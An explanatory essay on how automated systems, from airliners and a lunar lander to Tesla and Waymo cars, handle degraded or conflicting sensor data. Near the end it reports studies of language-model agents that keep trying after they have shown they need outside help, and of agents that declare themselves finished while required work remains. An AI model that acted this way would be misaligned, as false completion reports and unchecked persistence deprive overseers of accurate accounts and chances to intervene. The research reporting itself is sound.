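| ispace lunar lander, April 2023 | A correct altitude | Rejected it | Lander destroyed |
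| Air France 447, June 2009 | False airspeeds from iced probes | Rejected them and handed over | 228 people killed |

### How sensors vote

Airliners often carry three of a critical sensor so that software can compare the readings. The Airbus A330, the type involved in both the Qantas and the Air France accidents, measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, which are small tubes that face the oncoming air and measure its pressure. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of Air France 447, the flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both, because two readings alone don't show which is right.

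Taking the median of three airspeed readings works well when sensors fail separately. If the probes report 272, 270 and 97 knots, the median is 270 and the faulty reading has no effect. But ice crystals in a cloud can block several probes at once. In an example from the BEA, an A330 cruising at 272 knots would show only 97 knots with a badly iced probe. If two probes iced up equally, the readings would be 97, 97 and 272. The median would be 97, and the computers would reject the only correct probe as the outlier.

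Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a fourth identical probe would do little to prevent it, because that probe would fly through the same cloud. Monitoring how quickly the voted speed changes can help. The A330's computers switch to a degraded control mode if that speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check catches two probes icing up suddenly, but it could miss a slower blockage.

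BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. In two of them, the crew switched the autopilot back on while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. In December 2010, EASA issued a directive telling crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent with flight for 30 seconds. Pilots have to judge whether the speeds are plausible as well as whether they agree, because a false speed can last longer than 30 seconds. In one of the 13 cases, it lasted three minutes and 20 seconds.

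### False data that the software accepted

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The A330's computers therefore lower the nose automatically when the angle is too large.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. According to the Australian investigators' final report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another, so it might, for example, send an altitude as an angle.

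The flight control computers had a filter for false angles of attack:

1. Normally, they averaged the readings from sensors 1 and 2.
2. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, they accepted the next readings after the 1.2 seconds without checking them.

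Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past the filter. The first spike started the hold but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. The second was present just as the hold ended, so the computers averaged it with the reading from the good sensor. In Airbus's simulation of the event, a false 50.6 degrees and a true 2.3 degrees gave an average of about 26 degrees. Taking the median of all three sensors, as the A330 normally does for airspeed, would have given a value close to 2.3 degrees.

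The computers responded to the apparent stall by moving the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft dropped sharply, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt on to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other. The channels had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, so their commands disagreed, and the system transferred the elevators to another computer. But that computer used the same filter and received data from the same faulty unit, and less than three minutes later it commanded a second, milder dive.

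Peer reviews, a safety assessment and extensive simulations had all missed the flaw. Airbus had considered a different case, in which two angle-of-attack sensors failed in the same way and the filter rejected the correct one. The ATSB reports that Airbus judged this case "extremely improbable", a certification category for events expected less than once in a billion flight hours. A probability that low depends heavily on the sensors failing independently, and iced Pitot probes do not fail independently.

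After the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the filter. The maker of the air data unit agreed to improve the unit's self-test, which hadn't been designed to detect this kind of error. But the ATSB never found what triggered the fault. It knew of only three occurrences in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that lowers the nose automatically to help prevent a stall. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and didn't compare its readings with another sensor's before acting. Boeing added the software because the plane's larger engines made it unstable in some rare conditions, according to Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about flight safety.

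On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an improperly calibrated replacement angle-of-attack sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS acted on the sensor's false reading and repeatedly lowered the nose. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crew of its previous flight had met similar problems but didn't report them fully, and nobody fixed the fault, according to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*.

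Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds to a change in flight conditions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that the Lion Air pilots took longer, and that Boeing had not looked at repeated false activations. The repetition mattered because a pilot who corrected one nose-down command soon faced another. Indonesia's investigators identified several causes. According to Bellamy's (2019) summary of their report, they also criticised pilot reporting and training, and the oversight of the aircraft's certification.

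Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS again acted on false data, killing 157 people. The revised software compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off when they disagree. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that Boeing also improved its manuals and pilot training and said the software changes would prevent the Lion Air conditions from recurring. That is reasonable to expect if one sensor is faulty, but two sensors with the same error would still agree, so the comparison would not detect the fault.

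With only two sensors, software can detect that one is wrong but not which one. That is enough for MCAS because it can be switched off and pilots can fly the aircraft without it. An automatic function that must keep working after a sensor fails needs a third sensor or some other source of information.

### Correct data that the software rejected

On 26 April 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace was descending towards the Moon's Atlas crater. It measured its height above the ground with a laser rangefinder and also estimated its altitude from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. SpaceNews reports that the two altitudes agreed until the lander crossed the crater's rim. The ground there dropped by about three kilometres, and the laser reading correctly jumped by the same amount.

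The lander's software had a filter that rejected any altitude measurement too far from its estimate. ispace had included the filter to protect the lander if the laser rangefinder failed. The filter rejected the correct altitude and continued to block readings from the rangefinder after that.

ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) reports that at the end of the planned descent, the software estimated the altitude as zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up. The crater rim accounts for about three of those kilometres, and the announcement doesn't explain the rest. The lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s for touchdown, and it kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant and fell. A fall from five kilometres in lunar gravity lasts about 79 seconds and ends at roughly 460 km/h.

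As with the two sensors on the 737 MAX, a disagreement between the laser and the estimate couldn't show which was wrong. But a lander can't land safely with its altitude measurement switched off. Nobody was on board to question the estimate, and the lander couldn't wait for someone on Earth to investigate, because hovering uses propellant.

A terrain map would have helped by predicting the jump at the rim. ispace had originally planned to land on a flat plain called Lacus Somniorum, according to the Deccan Herald, and a sudden jump of three kilometres there would suggest a broken sensor. The company changed the site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. A filter that was reasonable for the original site was therefore dangerous for the new one.

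The lander's failure to touch down was also evidence that the altitude estimate was wrong. If the lander had really been close to the surface, it should have reached the ground within seconds. That failed prediction was a good reason for the software to try the rejected laser again, and it is an argument against rejecting a sensor permanently. Retrying might still have come too late, since the lander may not have had enough propellant left to descend another five kilometres safely.

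ispace said it would revise the software and simulate a wider range of landing conditions before its next two missions. It didn't need to change the hardware, which had worked.

### A correct alarm and a failed handover

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected conflicting airspeeds, and the autopilot and automatic engine control disconnected. Two co-pilots were at the controls because the captain was resting. The one flying took over immediately, so the handover was a success by the usual measure, takeover time.

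The pilot then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, although the ice had disrupted the displayed speeds for only about a minute. All 228 people on board were killed.

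The handover made the pilots' task harder in several ways, according to BEA:

- The degraded control mode removed the automatic protection against stalling and made the aircraft respond differently in roll.
- Several computers had identified the airspeed problem, but the warning display listed only its consequences. It mentioned a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast.
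- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, while early stall warnings sounded for only two.
- Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and reappeared, at times directing them to climb.

The stall warning also misled the crew. To prevent spurious warnings, the software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, and without valid readings it couldn't issue a stall warning. During the stall, the angle of attack rose above 40 degrees and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning. Like ispace's filter, this rule rejected data that would have revealed the danger.

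The crew had a fallback, in the runtime assurance sense, that worked without the failed airspeed sensor. Under Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots set a known pitch angle and engine power, which keep the aircraft at a safe speed. But the pilots had to recognise the problem before they could choose the procedure, and neither called for it. They had not trained for it at high altitude.

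BEA argues that the safety model failed at this point. Under that model, a crew was expected to stabilise the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The pilots couldn't stabilise the aircraft, and they couldn't diagnose the fault because both tasks competed for the same attention.

An automatic version of the procedure might have given the pilots time. Simulations of about the first 50 seconds showed that without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have gradually rolled to the left, but its height and pitch would have changed little. A simple controller that held the pitch and engine power steady and kept the wings level could have used the inertial sensors, which don't depend on the Pitot probes. Two surprised pilots would then not have had to take over at once, though nobody has shown from this accident that such a controller would be safer overall.

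After the accident, EASA banned one model of probe from A330s and A340s and allowed no more than one probe of a second model on each aircraft. Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed at high altitude and on approaching a stall. BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for this kind of fault and review when the stall warning switches off.

### What one investigation can establish

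Investigators can show that a particular sequence of events was enough to cause an accident. For Qantas 72, Airbus ran the recorded flight data through a simulation and found that the pilots' inputs could not have produced the initial dive. A false angle of attack lasting between 0.4 and 1 second could have produced it, and simulating that error reproduced the recorded elevator movements.

A single accident can also disprove an assumption on which a safety case depends. Designers had classified both the loss of airspeed data on the A330 and a malfunction of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Both classifications assumed that pilots would respond correctly, and in both cases investigators concluded that the accident had contradicted this assumption. EASA's test pilots later tried multiple blocked probes in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating for the A330. This is weak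 support, because the test pilots presumably knew what was coming and so couldn't reproduce the crew's surprise.

Investigators find it hard to establish whether a crew's response was unusual. BEA compared the Air France crew's response with those of crews on other flights. In the 13 cases it studied in detail, it found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so the Air France crew's failure to use it was typical. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flying limits, which suggests that the Air France crew's loss of control was unusual. But 13 safe outcomes would not be surprising even if one in ten such incidents ended in a crash, and investigators had left out other known cases for lack of data.

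One accident is also weak evidence of how often a fault will recur. Qantas 72 was the only known case of its kind in 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB concluded that this was within the certification limit of once in 10 million hours for a fault of that severity. The true rate was probably within the limit, but one event in that time can't confirm this, because it is consistent with any rate from about once in 5 million hours to once in 1.1 billion.

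Setting a policy from one accident is risky. Qantas 72 seems to show that software should reject suspicious data more readily, and the ispace crash seems to show the opposite. Neither investigation could count the flights on which a filter correctly blocked a bad reading, so neither shows how strict a filter should be. Air France 447 doesn't show that the autopilot should have stayed connected, because the autopilot would have been using false airspeeds.

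Investigations can also take too long to prevent the next accident. The final report on Lion Air 610 came out in October 2019, seven months after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

Operators can learn sooner from incidents that end safely if they examine what the crew did as well as the outcome. Before the Air France 447 accident, the airline, Airbus and the authorities knew that ice could block Pitot probes. According to the BEA, they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and the affected aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. They did not notice that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure.

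## Robotaxis and driver assistance in service

When a car's view degrades, it has to detect the problem, get help if it needs any, and then act safely. Official documents from 2026 describe a failure at each of these steps on public roads. Tesla's driver assistance gave late warnings, or none, in glare, fog and dust. During a power cut, Waymo's robotaxis requested more human help than the company's staff could give. Four months later, another Waymo car drove into a flood it had detected.

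### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in when necessary. UN Regulation 157, with its ten-second wait, doesn't cover such systems. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

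The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also showed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

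A warning that late is almost useless. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' data took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. At 100 km/h, a driver with that response time would need about five and a half seconds' warning to stop behind a stationary vehicle.

A driver who is watching the road should respond faster than that, and can see the fog without a warning. But the driver can't see how well the cameras are working in it. The car may still hold its lane after it has stopped detecting the vehicle in front.

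Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. It later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. By Tesla's analysis, the update would apparently have made no difference to the other six.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million. In its opening notice, NHTSA expressed concern about both the original detector and the updated one, and listed six more recent incidents to examine. It still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

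NHTSA then sent Tesla 24 numbered requests on 2 July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) includes these:

- In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants the reasons, and any tests of how this affected drivers' ability to respond.
- Tesla must describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they cause. It must also state any trade-offs it observed, such as more missed detections.
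- For both the old and the new detector, Tesla must supply the alarm threshold and the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and missed detections.
- Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, and how long after that the driver gets an alert.

Removing the chime probably made drivers slower to respond. In Zhang and colleagues' data, sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 39 metres. A quieter alert could still be defensible if most alerts were false and drivers had learned to ignore them. The counts that NHTSA requested should show whether most alerts were false.

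NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to watch more closely in fog. The agency requested test results for "direct photon-counting", which Tesla announced in April 2025 as a way to eliminate the effect of glare on its cameras, and asked whether Tesla adjusted the alarm threshold because of it. Tesla's claim about photon-counting, as NHTSA reports it, covers glare but not fog or dust.

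The answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash and the changes made to reduce false alarms. The answer about the softened alert was still due in August. None of the answers appears to be public yet. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that the investigation was still running in October 2026.

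### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. The assistant advises the car but doesn't drive it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that their requests for confirmation formed a backlog.

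Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a fuller account. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to go out and move it. Waymo says some of the stops were in ordinary congestion rather than at dark signals. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, at least three-quarters of the crossings at those signals would have involved no long stop.

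SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is evidently the number of stops, because there were only 829 cars.

To see how such a backlog grows, suppose, with invented numbers, that the remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute. On a normal day 30 arrive each minute, and the cars get answers almost at once. In a power cut 60 arrive, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits five minutes. If arrivals then fall back to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

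Deferring can therefore go from safe to useless quickly. In the earlier worked example, deferring stopped being better than aborting once one request in six was not answered in time. If an answer must come within two minutes to help, every request in this queue from the first four minutes is answered in time, but no later request is answered in time while the surge lasts.

Waymo couldn't have learned this from response times on normal days, when one car's uncertainty is mostly unrelated to another's. A power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once, much as ice crystals block several Pitot probes at once.

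The order in which staff answer requests matters too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is 150th in the queue for help, answering the car behind it first achieves nothing. Smith suggests that poor handling of requests could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

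Smith also objects to where the cars waited. He says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, should arguably count as level 3 instead of level 4. A level 4 car must reach safety by itself, and a car stopped in a busy junction has arguably not done so.

#### Letting the cars decide

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It has added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's product director told city supervisors in March that the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at all in a region-wide outage. Axios'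 *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) quotes a Waymo lawyer as saying that at such times the car should "trust its opinion and proceed", even without a reply.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A long queue means a car that defers waits longer for an answer, but it doesn't make continuing any more dangerous, so a car should go ahead in some cases where it would normally ask. In the queue example, if the cars settled half their questions themselves, requests would drop to 30 a minute and no backlog would form.

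The safety of the fix depends on how often the cars make the right decision when their confidence is low, and the 7,000 crossings don't show how often that is. A human confirmed some of those crossings. In the rest, the car was presumably confident enough to proceed without requesting confirmation, but the fix applies to cases in which it would have requested it.

The blackout notice also has to reach the cars. The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and outside experts at first suspected a lost connection instead of a backlog. An earthquake could cut the cars off from both the remote staff and the notice not to contact them. A car that inferred a blackout from several dark traffic lights in a row wouldn't depend on the notice.

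Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that the failure during the outage should have been obvious in advance because California loses power all the time. Waymo told California that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the state's current rule-making.

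Disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to severe congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and the mayor asked the state for rules on robotaxis in emergencies and at large events, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The article doesn't explain what disabled the cars, so this is only weak evidence that the fix has failed.

### The car that detected a flood and drove on

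On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away but injured nobody, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

In this case, the sensors worked and the car detected the water without human help, but the software chose the wrong action. Slowing down helps much less in a flood than in fog, because the water is equally deep at any speed.

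With the figures from the worked example, driving on is better than stopping in a live lane only if the chance of harm is below 1.5%. Driving into water that the software had classed as possibly impassable seems unlikely to meet that test. The car would have needed about 32 metres to stop from 40 mph at 5 m/s², or 64 metres on a road wet enough to halve its deceleration. Waymo's description doesn't include the distance at which the car detected the water.

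Waymo says the defect occurs only on higher-speed roads. The recall report gives no cause, but one plausible explanation is that the designers set the software to generally avoid stopping in fast traffic, where a stationary car is a hazard, and made no exception for dangers that slowing down can't reduce.

The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with the affected versions of Waymo's driverless system. Waymo owns the vehicles and applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

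Like aviation's approach ban, this moves the decision earlier, when a safe alternative is still easy. But it relies on forecasts and maps, which can miss a flood from a burst water main, and it doesn't appear to change what a car does if it meets deep water anyway.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May, when NHTSA required the company to file an amended report describing it (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, letter dated 11 May 2026).

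Another Waymo recall suggests that a finished remedy will also need testing in service. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones, Waymo made its software better at recognizing these zones and made the cars slow down in them. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

This is the opposite of its response to the power cut, but both could be right. A construction zone usually causes problems for a few cars at a time, so their requests are unlikely to form a long queue.

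Despite the changes, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways later in 2026 after three of its cars entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, and Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm can make a car brake for no reason, and NHTSA spent over four years investigating Teslas that braked unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened the case with 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the case covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, with no crashes or injuries, when it closed on 29 June 2026.

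That is one report for every 27 cars, and there were probably more incidents than reports, since many drivers wouldn't report a single sudden slowdown. The absence of crashes is reassuring, because if more than about one in 8,600 of these incidents had led to a crash, NHTSA would probably have recorded at least one. But the case covered unexpected braking in general, so it doesn't show how often degraded camera images were the cause.

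False alarms also produce more complaints than missed detections, because a driver notices every false braking but notices a missed detection only if something goes wrong. NHTSA's count for the braking case includes 1,182 reports made to its own defects office, while its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for the visibility case. A company that mainly responds to complaints would therefore tend to make its detectors less sensitive.

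Chow's method of working backwards from a setting can show how that choice weighs crashes against false brakings. A hypothetical change that prevented all 25,900 false brakings but caused nine crashes like those in the visibility case would be worthwhile only if an average crash were less than about 2,900 times as bad as a false braking. Since one of the nine crashes was fatal, few people would accept that ratio. The real cases involved different sets of cars and possibly different functions, so this example doesn't describe any choice that Tesla made.

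### What the records leave out

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility. The 3.2 million vehicles include cars whose owners may seldom or never use FSD, and even regular users may rarely drive in thick fog. Nine crashes would mean one every 560,000 miles if FSD had covered 5 million miles in poor visibility, or one every 11 million miles if it had covered 100 million.

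NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures won't separate miles in fog from miles in sunshine. To find out whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog, NHTSA would also need the human crash rate in similar conditions.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA identified numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no data from a crash that destroys the car's communications equipment, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the count.

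Waymo's records are also incomplete. It first said the number of stops during the power cut was confidential, then released it three weeks later while reserving the right to withhold such figures in future. According to SFCTA, the company declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote staff it has relative to the size of its fleet. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether it now has enough staff for the next surge. Waymo also cautions that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help.

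Records of successful warnings and aborts are even scarcer. A Tesla driver who gets an alert in fog and takes over safely leaves no crash report. The nine crashes could therefore be nine failures out of 20 dangerous encounters or nine out of a million.

The alarm counts that NHTSA requested could help estimate how often the detector was wrong, but only if Tesla can reliably determine afterwards whether the cameras' view was degraded. Tesla can't use the detector's own output for this, because the detector's accuracy is what is being checked.

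The flood recall has the same gap. Waymo described one car that drove into deep water, but did not say how many others stopped in time or slowed down and crossed harmlessly. If hundreds of cars had safely crossed puddles that the software classed as possibly impassable, the decision to drive on would look more reasonable, and a rule to stop at every such puddle would leave many cars stranded in the rain.

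## Where the comparison with pilots holds and where it fails

An automated car that drives on into fog seems to make the same mistake as a pilot who flies on into cloud, but the causes and remedies may differ. In *VFR Into IMC Through the Lens of Behavioral Economics*, Deane, Tranter and O'Mahony attribute the pilots' decisions to misreading the weather, overconfidence, and gambling to avoid a loss. A controller can also misread the weather, but whether it can have anything like the other two weaknesses depends largely on how its developers trained it.

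### Perception

The pilots who continued in Wiegmann and Goh's simulator overestimated visibility by 1.4 nautical miles on average. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a more extreme error in a small model that answers questions about images. The model chose the name of a photographed dish from four options and stated its confidence. It was right 99% of the time on clear photographs. When Ferdous darkened them to 15% of their original brightness and added noise, the model's accuracy fell to 22%, no better than guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.029, to 0.87.

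In milder conditions, the probabilities the model computed for its own words were a better indicator of whether its answers were right. Under heavy motion blur, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96. In the darkest images the AUROC fell to 0.62, which can't be reliably distinguished from chance with a sample of 100.

Detectors built for driving don't all fail like this. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection scores fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. Confidence scores from the YOLO family of detectors best matched real accuracy. DETR, a different design, degraded most in bad conditions, keeping about 69% of its clear-weather score on average. A developer could reasonably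 consider these differences when choosing a detector.

A pilot in thick cloud can see that visibility is gone, but an AI model may not detect that its visual input is missing. Asadi (2026), in *Mirage*, reports that leading AI models readily described images that nobody had given them. Driving tests can hide this problem because a model can score well without using the image. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), the correct answer in one widely used set of driving questions is "going straight" about 78.6% of the time. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a benchmark that includes damaged images and questions with no image.

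A pilot can easily miss a gradual decline in the view because they judge it partly against how it looked a few minutes ago. A model that processes each image separately doesn't make this comparison. But a monitor designed to detect sudden changes, such as the A330's check for a fall of 30 knots in one second, can also miss a gradual one.

Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. The check should compare each image with a fixed standard as well as with the previous image, and developers should test the whole system on blank images to see whether its confidence falls.

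### Motive

A controller doesn't want to get home as a pilot might, but training can make it press on in a similar way if it rewards finishing and never rewards giving up. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out that reasoning models typically earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a refusal, so any chance of being right gives trying a higher expected reward than refusing. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents that use software tools, also gives no positive reward for correctly abstaining.

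*Knowing When to Quit* proposes scoring a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is a version of Chow's rule. Suppose a controller scores 1 for completing a trip, 0 for aborting and −H for a crash, and continuing ends in a crash with probability p. Continuing scores (1 − p) − H × p on average, which is better than aborting only if p is below 1/(1 + H). If H is 1, the controller should continue as long as the probability of a crash is below 0.5. For it to abort at the 0.006 threshold from the earlier worked example, H has to be about 166.

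#### Do trained models persist with failing plans?

Experiments since 2025 have had mixed results. They used language models on text and software tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about vehicles.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with added obstacles, some of which only outside help could remove, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. They tested eight models in 19,371 runs. Where the agents needed outside help, they had gathered enough evidence to show it in 98.6% of runs, after an average of seven or eight steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued until the 80-step budget ran out.

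Adding a tool for handing the task to a human cut that share to 6.7%, even though agents could already stop and report an unverified result. The tool had a small drawback, as in ten runs the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards completion. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training, and results differed widely between models. The two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of budget, while Kimi K2.5 did in more than 70% of runs.

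Carrying on too long may have causes other than a sunk-cost effect. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested for that effect more directly in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They gave search agents a record of either ten searches down a dead end or ten irrelevant searches, then measured how often the agents switched to the productive route. The dead-end record reduced switching in eight of nine models. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points in seven of them, but in the eighth, Qwen3-Next, switching fell from 87% to 23.5%.

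It made no detectable difference whether the record described the searches as the agent's own work or someone else's. People who persist because of sunk cost are usually protecting their own investment, so the record itself, rather than sunk cost, probably influenced the models' next searches.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, also found little sign that it matters who made the earlier decision. In 6,500 trials, they asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to make or advise on investment decisions. When it divided $20 million between two divisions, it gave an average of $4.65 million to a failing division that it had chosen earlier, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had chosen it. Human subjects in the original experiment gave the most money to failing divisions they had chosen themselves.

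The model did back a failing division, with 69% of the money on average, when the prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed that division for over 20 years. But the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division, so the model may simply have acted in the character's financial interest.

Other results differ just as much between models. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition, while the effect in humans was about 35 percentage points. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a fishing game in which players lose their partial catch if they switch to another animal. The study measured how much better switching had to be before a player was equally likely to switch or stay. The ideal score is 0, but humans averaged 3.17, GPT-5 4.55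 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 games. Centaur scored −1.68, which means it switched too readily.

Agents can also stop too early. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 219 reached the action limit.

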